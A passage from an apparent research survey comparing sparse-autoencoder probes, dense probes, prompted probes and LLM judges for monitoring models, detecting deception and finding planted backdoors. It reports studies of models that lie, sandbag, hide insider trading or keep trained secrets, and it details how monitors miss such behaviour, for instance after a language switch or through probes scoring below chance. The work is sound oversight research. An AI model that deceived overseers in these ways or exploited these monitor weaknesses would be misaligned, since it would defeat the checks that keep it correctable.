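They built the comparison around an imaginary practitioner with a set of tools, $B$. The practitioner fits five kinds of classifier to the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. A second practitioner does the same with SAE probes, $S$, added to the set. The value of the SAEs is the difference between the two winners on separate test data:

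$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*_{B \cup S}\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*_{B}\big),$$

where $m^*$ is the winner on validation data. The difference can be negative, because an SAE probe can win on the validation data by luck and then do worse.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe won the selection on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. That is unsurprising, since a dense probe with plenty of data has little need of help. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore looked for conditions in which a dense probe should struggle:

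- **Scarce data.** They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- **Imbalanced data.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Mislabelled data.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then unreliable too, so they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe of 128 latents.
- **Shifted data.** They trained on ordinary examples and tested on altered ones in eight tasks, again with a direct comparison.

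The SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four settings. In some settings the practitioner selected them for as many as 40 datasets, but the test scores did not rise. On the shifted data they often did worse than logistic regression.

A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99 but failed on shifted data. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent was inactive on the French phrase. An overseer reading its label, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected this failure. A monitor for requests about explosives could fail in the same way when a user switches language.

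An overseer could try to prevent such failures by reading the latents' labels and dropping those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model do this for three tasks. On two of them, the AUROC on shifted data rose by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. Relevant latents that failed to generalise were therefore a larger part of the problem than misleading ones.

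Dense probes, which use raw activations, may not generalise either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared them with sparse autoencoder features for detecting whether a question is answerable, using one familiar dataset and four others. Dense probes did better on the familiar dataset, but the performance of both methods varied widely on the other four.

Overseers usually have thousands of harmless examples but only a handful of harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 latents, on between one and ten spam emails. Using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045. The benefit did not clearly extend to text messages. Still, overseers can use their harmless examples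 with any kind of probe, so scarcity alone is a weak reason to train an SAE.

### Successes that simpler methods matched

Kantamneni and colleagues found some tasks on which SAEs looked useful, then tried to get the same results without them. One task used CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The activations of an SAE latent that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the original label in 25% of cases. The researchers then found that logistic regression on the raw activations also identified mislabelled sentences.

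On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the single SAE latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled sentences. The latent is better suited to finding suspicious labels for a person to check than to replacing the classifier.

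Another apparent success came from a dataset of human and AI-written text, where a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 was active mainly on full stops. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a detector could score well without learning anything about writing style. The researchers found the same flaw with logistic regression when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it scored highest on punctuation.

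Using SAEs was more convenient because public sites already have labels for many latents. SAEs can also list several cues separately, while a probe combines them into one direction and may hide all but the strongest. The labels still need checking. One latent identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically labeled as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

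The third success depended on how a probe combines tokens. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal, that SAE latents could match or slightly beat raw activations on biology-related text. They max-pooled both the latents and the raw-activation baseline, keeping the highest value that each latent or activation number reached anywhere in the text. This makes sense for latents, since a high value at any point may mean that the concept is present, but much less sense for the individual numbers in a raw activation, which have no particular meaning on their own.

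Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 datasets with a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns which tokens to weight:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t^\top \mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t^\top \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{x}_u^\top \mathbf{q}}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much each token counts and $\mathbf{v}$ scores the concept. When every method used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6%, but adding the attention-pooled probe to the baselines reduced this to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had come from using the whole text, which a dense probe can also do.

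### Why OpenAI's results were more favourable

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (April 2025), Tillman and Mossing reported better results for SAEs on a version of GPT-4o. They tested four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, spotting false answers to obscure factual questions, and judging whether film reviews were positive. SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in most of these tasks. The exception was film reviews, at least when training data was limited.

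The study also tested prompted probing, which neither earlier study had tried. The monitor adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and runs the model on the extended text. A linear probe then reads the activation at the last token, where the question leads the model to gather the relevant information. Prompted probing needed the fewest labels to reach a given score, and with plentiful labels it performed about as well as the SAE probes. Combining it with an SAE did not substantially improve the results.

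*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) later tested the idea on kinds of attack missing from the training data, using 13 safety benchmarks. Adding a request to classify the input raised AUROC by up to about four percentage points. The request helped even when its categories were meaningless, while adding unrelated text did little.

Tillman and Mossing compared these methods with asking GPT-4o for a yes or no. GPT-4o was a strong baseline when labels were scarce, but every kind of probe could beat it with enough training data, and by a wide margin at detecting false answers. They put little effort into wording the question and did not let the model reason first, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. They also mention that a much smaller model, trained specifically for moderation on other data, matched or slightly beat their best methods for harassment and violence.

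The three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Study | How the SAE probe combines tokens | Latents used | Main rival on raw activations | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Highest value, or one fixed token | 1 to 50 | Linear probe | Worse, mainly on shifted data |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token; highest value on 60 datasets | 16 or 128 | Best of five methods, plus attention-pooling | No average gain |
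| Tillman and Mossing | Highest value | About 1,000 | Linear probe on the last token | Better on most tasks |

Pooling is probably the largest factor. The SAE probes in the OpenAI study could use the whole passage, while the raw-activation probe used only one token. Tillman and Mossing tried max-pooling the raw activations, which worsened performance, but they did not try an attention-pooled probe. Their results therefore don't show whether the SAE was necessary or any sensible way of combining tokens would have worked as well.

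How much pooling helps depends on which tokens carry the information. Smith and colleagues found only a small benefit from pooling, and they suggest that Gemma's information about a harmful request is concentrated at the token that ends the user's turn. The last token also seems to hold most of the signal in film reviews. The SAE's score on that task improved when Tillman and Mossing read it at only the last token instead of pooling.

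The SAEs also differed. OpenAI's had about 512,000 latents and was trained further on 7.7 billion tokens of chats, whereas most Gemma Scope SAEs had no further training on chats. Better coverage of chats helped in the DeepMind study, so it may have helped here. But even OpenAI's SAE had trouble with shifted data. Four tests shifted the data between English and other languages or between single messages and conversations. In two of them, SAE probes did worse than last-token probes that had the same score on familiar data. Prompted probes did as well or better in all four.

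*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that positive and negative results of this kind need not conflict, because the studies differ in their inputs, classifiers and baselines. For an overseer, SAE probes have a fairly narrow practical use. One may be worth using if a good SAE for the model already exists, there is no computing budget for an extra prompt, and the SAE probe beats an attention-pooled probe on shifted data.

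### Concepts taken from an SAE's own labels

All of these tests start with concepts that people chose, but a dictionary might do better on concepts its own labels describe. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote passages expressing each concept, and each method trained on 144 labelled examples per concept. The test also included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For example, a detector for river banks would have to ignore banks that lend money.

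The scores below are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 |

Both SAE rows use the same dictionaries, and the large difference between them comes from how the researchers picked the latent. The dictionary usually had a latent that tracked the concept quite well, but it was often not the latent labelled with that concept. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the low score, since automatic labels tend to describe individual words rather than broader ideas. An overseer could avoid the problem by using labelled examples to choose latents, but a linear probe trained on the same examples would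 do slightly better.

On AxBench, word counts scored almost as well as the best latent, which suggests that many of the concepts could be identified from vocabulary. AxBench is therefore a better test of detecting topics than of detecting something like harmful intent, because a penetration tester and a criminal may use the same words.

AxBench also tests steering, where SAEs were much further behind. On a scale from 0 to 2, adding an instruction to the prompt scored 0.894 and SAEs scored 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison was unfair to SAEs. When they used labelled data to select and describe the latents, SAEs came close to the AxBench score of 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. As in detection, much of the improvement depended on supervision.

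### Supervised and unsupervised methods on broader concepts

Many concepts have more than two values. "Animal", for instance, covers mammals, birds and reptiles, each with many members. *MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens et al., 2026) compares ten methods on six such concepts in four models. Each method identifies a region of activation space for the concept. The researchers sample points from that region, push the model's activations towards them and have a language model judge the output. For "animal", a method scores well if the model writes about many different animals while staying fluent and following its instructions. *MaxBench* tests steering, so its results are only indirect evidence about detection.

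On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, SAEs scored 0.99 out of 2. Two much older unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and factor analysis, look for the main directions in which a set of activations varies. They scored between 1.54 and 1.59, as did the supervised probes and difference of means. A lack of labels therefore doesn't fully explain the SAEs' low score.

The older methods did have more relevant data. Appapogu and colleagues fitted them to sentences about the concept in question, so someone had already named it, while the SAEs were trained on general text. The scoring also put SAEs at a disadvantage, because the researchers sampled points around the concept's average activation for the older methods but around zero for SAEs. On Gemma-3-1B, random points around that average scored 1.39 without any learned directions, though this worked much less well on the other models.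 No method consistently beat prompting on reasonably capable models.

These lightweight methods seem worth trying before an SAE when an overseer has a named concept and some relevant text. They cannot replace a general dictionary when nobody knows which text to collect.

### Whether probing is a fair test of SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the raw-activation probes did best there. Critics pointed out that a model might represent some concepts more cleanly at other layers. At the wrong layer, a dense probe can still combine many weak cues, which a probe with 16 latents cannot do. The researchers agreed that a fixed layer could favour the dense probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. Searching over layers for both methods would show whether it did.

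A more basic objection is that SAEs were never meant for this task. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, argued after the DeepMind study that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

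Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but he took the large shortfall as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also said that the probing result was only one of several reasons his team gave SAE research a lower priority. The drop in the reconstruction probe's score supports part of his reply, because it shows a loss in the SAE itself, regardless of any objections to sparse classifiers.

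Marks's objection limits what we can conclude about discovery from the results. A linear probe learns the definition of harm in the labels, while an SAE may learn a slightly different one that the model uses. One commenter on the DeepMind study called the model's version "schmarmful" intent. If the two definitions differ, the SAE will score worse on the labelled test even if its latent predicts the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested testing this by having both methods predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it.

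## Detecting deception

Deception is harder to label than harmful intent because the text alone does not show whether a false statement is a lie. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may be mistaken, or it may be lying by stating something it has reason to think is false. A researcher who wants examples of lies therefore has to establish what the model believes as well as what is true. In practice, a model's belief means the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one.

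### Working out what a model believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether the model states those beliefs). Many earlier tests of honesty had measured accuracy instead. On MASK, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. In each test, the model answers a question asked neutrally, then answers it again under pressure, for example while cast as a press officer whose employer has something to hide. If the second answer contradicts the first, it counts as a lie.

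This method assumes that the model still holds its first belief when it gives the second answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a case where this assumption may be wrong. They told Google's Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answer was sincere.

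Roleplay causes a different problem, because an author who writes a lying character is not trying to fool the reader. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

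A model can also give a false answer by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead without planning to mislead anyone. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only to respond to the name. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To tell strategic deception from a reflex, a researcher has to vary what the model knows about its listener and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

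These difficulties affect real datasets. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings designed to make models lie. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed.

### The Apollo Research probe

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained it on the pairs that Bajwa and Poesio later reused, in which the same unfinished factual statement follows an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They cut the last five words from each statement and trained on a single layer's activations at the last five remaining tokens.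 The detector averages the probe's score over the tokens of a new answer and flags the answer if the average is above a threshold that 1% of ordinary chat replies exceed.

The test scenarios look quite different from the training pairs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, describe four of them:

- **Roleplaying.** The model is in a simple scenario that gives it an opportunity to lie.
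- **Insider trading, report.** The model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information.
- **Insider trading, confirm.** After hiding its use of inside information, the model has to say whether it used any.
- **Sandbagging.** The model has instructions to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others.

GPT-4o labelled the responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. Yoo and Skapars excluded the ambiguous ones, which made up 38% of the 1,995 responses in the version they used. This is reasonable for testing whether the probe works at all, but a monitor in use would have to score ambiguous responses too.

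Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary replies, scored above it, but the detector uses the average token score for each reply. When they corrected this, recall on the roleplaying scenarios fell to 73.2%.

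A small example shows how the mistake could matter so much. Suppose that 97 honest replies of 200 tokens each score low, and three honest replies of five tokens each score high. The high-scoring tokens are less than 0.1% of the total, so the token-based threshold falls among the low scores. The threshold therefore flags all three short replies, and the false positive rate is at least 3% instead of 1%. A looser threshold catches more lies, but it also flags more honest answers.

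### False alarms when lies are rare

Even the original figures would leave an overseer with mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are deceptive, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of a million answers, 100 are deceptive, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged answers, or 0.94%, are deceptive.

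Better recall can't fix this, since perfect recall would add only five correct alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a researcher would need to see no false alarms in about 32,000 honest answers, and the roleplaying set that Yoo and Skapars used has 59.

The same detector could be very useful on answers that are already suspected. If an investigator has 200 transcripts and 20 are deceptive, the detector would catch 19 of the 20 and raise about two false alarms, so around 91% of its alarms would be correct. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors add some evidence to a wider investigation, from a strong hope, that they support confident claims about what a model believes. A moderately accurate detector is enough only for the weak hope.

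### Where probes fail on Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lie. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, such as the world, the model itself or something the model knows about the user. Existing detectors, including probes like Apollo's, did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

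In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran further tests on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. They trained probes on the benchmark's training examples plus 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary logistic regression probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at layers one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model, in that order. The last column is for a probe trained and tested on separate halves of the same dataset.

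| Dataset | The lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model claims to be, say, a human, because the prompt tells it to | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer when the right one might help someone cause harm | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
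| Harm-pressure knowledge | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The probe trained on other lies does worse than chance on the last dataset. Its AUROC of 0.13 means that it scores the honest answer higher than the deceptive one in 87% of pairs. Kretschmar and colleagues had already found the same thing with Llama 3.3 70B, where a probe scored 0.12. Reversing the probe would fix this dataset but make it fail on the convincing game, and an overseer who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't know whether to reverse it.

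Moustafa and colleagues conclude that a model represents a plain fabrication in the opposite way to a denial made under safety pressure. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe is responding to caution, because in this dataset the lying model declines to help with something dangerous and the honest model admits that it could. The high scores in the last column show that something in the activations separates the two classes, but it could be any regular difference between them. Those probes also had an easier input, because they read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

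Some of the labels are doubtful as well. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety restrictions check the harm-pressure choice data for Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If it was correct in many of those cases, even a perfect lie detector would score badly.

To get more trustworthy labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. One model used feminine forms when it translated a user's sentence into French, then denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

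The Apollo probe scored 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested and 0.52 on these trained lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat was wrong for these lies. The probe did no better when a prompt alone told a model to keep the gender secret, so training was not the only cause of the drop.

A second probe did somewhat better. It reads the activation at the point where the model answers yes or no when asked whether it lied. Its balanced accuracy was 0.65 on the trained lies but 0.85 on the prompted version of the gender secret, so for this probe, training does seem to have lowered accuracy.

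### Asking a model about the answer

The black-box alternative is to ask a language model whether an answer is a lie. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers compared such methods with others on models that make statements they believe to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the work, reports that simple approaches did best. A model that judged its own answers in a separate conversation detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, even if it had been trained to lie. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Apollo-style probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

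Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, aiming to improve on simply asking them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting. A fine-tuned model can learn far more complicated rules than a linear probe, so the failure to generalise is not just a weakness of linear probes. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. Models also detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves.

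A competition in July 2026 gave a more direct comparison. EleutherAI used a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to catch lies by models of 27 to 120 billion parameters. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of plain claims and decided twice whether the reply was honest, with the order of the options swapped the second time. This method reached a mean AUROC of 0.926, while the three activation probes the organisers supplied as baselines scored between 0.57 and 0.64.

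Adding white-box information raised EleutherAI's score to 0.945. Most of the added information came from the suspect model's preference for "yes" or "no" when it was asked to audit the reply. The team used a linear probe only for transcripts with tool use in which the judge found no factual claim to check. Each of the five linear probes they tested ranked lies below honest answers on at least one new dataset.

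The judge's success depended heavily on the kind of lie in the competition. EleutherAI points out that many of the lies were factual claims that a judge could check from its own knowledge, so the task was partly fact-checking. A small judge would have more trouble with a false account of the suspect's own aims, or of specialised work it can't follow. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, argues that black-box monitoring has structural limits and that white-box methods are more promising. That may be true for lies that leave nothing in the text to check, but the probes tested so far have not been reliable on such lies either.

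### SAE latents as deception detectors

If probes fail because they mix deception with other things, an SAE might help by giving deception its own latent. Moustafa and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-27B by training seven kinds of probe on the raw activations of one layer, and the same seven on the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. The table gives AUROC for logistic regression, then for the probes trained on half of each dataset.

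| Dataset | Raw activations, other lies | SAE latents, other lies | Raw activations, same dataset | SAE latents, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The two inputs give similar results, but three of the four comparisons on other lies are between detectors at or below chance, so they are weak evidence of which input is better. The last two columns are more informative and suggest that the SAE kept most of the information a probe could use to separate lies from honest answers within a dataset. Its latents did not help a probe generalize from one kind of lie to another.

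Moustafa and colleagues describe the harm-pressure datasets as the main exception, where SAE latents improved some scores, but no probe's AUROC rose by more than 0.01 on either dataset. The clearest gain was in recall on harm-pressure knowledge, where a probe that allows for interactions between inputs went from 0.20 to 0.36. But its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it probably caught more lies only by flagging more answers of every kind. The largest AUROC gain from SAE latents was on the convincing game, where a difference-of-means probe rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

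An overseer without labelled lies could instead search the dictionary for latents whose labels mention deception. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide their side. The model is given the record of a game in progress, told that it secretly leads one faction, and must answer when the other players ask which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

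The researchers then looked at Gemma Scope latents while a Gemma 2 model lied. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples. Of the latents they expected to see, only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. They also turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. Turning down the latents for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

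This result is a reason not to trust latents' labels, and it fits the AxBench finding that latents chosen by label are poor detectors. It is weaker evidence that the dictionaries contain nothing about deception. A latent labelled "deception and betrayal" may track text about deceit, such as the plot of a novel, rather than deceit by the model. The game is also a roleplay, so by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's argument, the model may not have intended to deceive anyone.

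DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared SAE activations between the responses that made the trade and those that refused. The two groups formed separate clusters in two-dimensional plots. However, making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it, and the main text does not compare the SAE with raw activations. The labels of the latents that differed most include financial transactions, securities regulation and code for executing trades, which suggests that the plots may simply separate trading from refusing to trade.

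### SAEs as a diagnosis of a probe

Researchers can also use an SAE to explain a detector rather than as the detector itself. The probe still detects deception, and researchers read the SAE's labels to find out what the probe responds to. The SAE does not need a higher AUROC than the probe for this, but it does need to explain the probe correctly and, preferably, predict where it will fail.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, do this for a probe that separates true statements from false ones on Gemma-2-9B, with an AUROC of 0.98 even when the model has instructions to answer deceptively. If $\mathbf{w}$ holds the probe's weights, its score on the SAE's reconstruction is, apart from a constant,

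$$\mathbf{w}^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{d}_i).$$

Each latent's contribution is therefore its activity multiplied by how closely its direction aligns with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents first by alignment alone, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each one. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists.

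They then deleted latents in sets of 16 and measured how often the model changed its answer and how far the probe's score moved.

| Latents deleted | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents most aligned with the probe moved its score about three times as much as those that ranked high on both alignment and activity, but changed half as many answers. A researcher who explained the probe by listing its best-aligned latents would therefore miss much of what affects the model's answers. A list that also accounts for activity is better, because its 16 latents changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's direction, which changed 18.1%.

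None of these latents simply turns honesty on or off. In a separate run on 800 statements, deleting the latents high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues did not test whether a probe restricted to the latents that the model uses would work better on new kinds of lie. It might not, because a detector can work well by detecting a side effect of deception, as long as the side effect is always there.

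Yoo and Skapars do test generalisation, using principal components instead of SAE latents. They used the SAE only in a side check, which found that the components with the most variance align best with the SAE's directions. Their probe, trained on the roleplaying scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.874 on insider trading (confirm), 0.706 on insider trading (report) and 0.606 on sandbagging. They also used labelled examples from each new scenario to search for sets of components that generalise better. Using the sets they found, of about 8 to 15 components, a probe trained only on roleplaying scored 0.929 on the report scenario and 0.832 on sandbagging. The components therefore contained the information needed to generalise, but the ordinary probe gave more weight to other components.

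The researchers next tried to find good components without any data from the new scenarios. They showed a language model the roleplaying examples at each end of a component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would carry over to other scenarios. The model rated contrasts that depended on wording, such as an explicit "No", lower than general tactics, such as deflecting a question instead of giving details. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the report scenario, closing 78% of the gap to the search that used labels. It scored 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25% of the gap.

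These gains are larger than those Kantamneni and colleagues got by pruning SAE latents in a similar way, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. They also came from a method that needs no dictionary and very little computation. An SAE provides many more directions to inspect, and perhaps cleaner ones, but a developer repairing a deception probe could reasonably start with principal components.

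## Finding planted shortcuts and backdoors

Researchers can disagree about what a model believed when it told a staged lie. Planted flaws avoid most of that dispute because researchers know what they trained into the model and can check whether a tool helps find or remove it. The difficulty is testing the tool without giving away the flaw. An investigator who knows to look for a hospital's tag on X-rays has a much easier job than one who knows only that something may be wrong.

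### Early tests on image models

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this difference directly. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after giving the images of one class a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images from other classes. They counted a model as flawed if this moved more than 85% of its predictions to the altered class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

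The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation: maps of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction, scores for how much the prediction depends on a user-supplied concept, and lists of the most influential training images. Pixel maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but both had trouble with the blur. When the researchers looked only at ordinary images, as someone unaware of the shortcut would, none of the three methods reliably exposed it. The pixel maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it.

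In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had no warning about shortcuts, the median rating for a flawed model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those using concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure that works across all kinds of explanation and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

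In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a benchmark by planting 12 trojans, another name for backdoors, in an image classifier. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture made the model classify it as "bullfrog", and a fork already in the scene made it classify the picture as "cicada". Other trojans responded to the style of an image, such as a texture like jaguar fur.

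Casper and colleagues gave images containing the trigger to sixteen tools that highlight important pixels, and most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector. They also tested nine tools that generate images from scratch to push the model towards a chosen answer. These tools need no examples of the trigger, but they need to be given the wrong answer it causes. The researchers showed the generated images to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options. No single tool got people above 50% correct on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and none of the nine worked reliably for the style trojans.

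Images generated to excite internal neurons linked to the wrong answer helped people less than images generated to produce the answer itself, which is relevant to tools that look inside a model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually involves several neurons, and that studying many of them brings up distracting features. SAEs are meant to fix the first problem, but a dictionary with thousands of latents could bring up even more distracting features. The researchers also warn that planted trojans may be easier to find than natural bugs, because training on a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response.

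### Removing a shortcut by hand

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of SAEs on a planted shortcut. Its method, SHIFT, edits a classifier by deleting the latents that a person considers irrelevant to the classifier's task. In the test, the classifier had to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get a perfect score by detecting gender alone.

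The procedure has four steps:

1. **Train the classifier.** Marks and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only the biased data.
2. **Rank the latents by causal effect.** They estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if each latent were zero, and kept the 67 latents with large effects.
3. **Strike out the irrelevant ones.** They read text that activated each latent and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
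4. **Delete and retest.** They set those 55 latents to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

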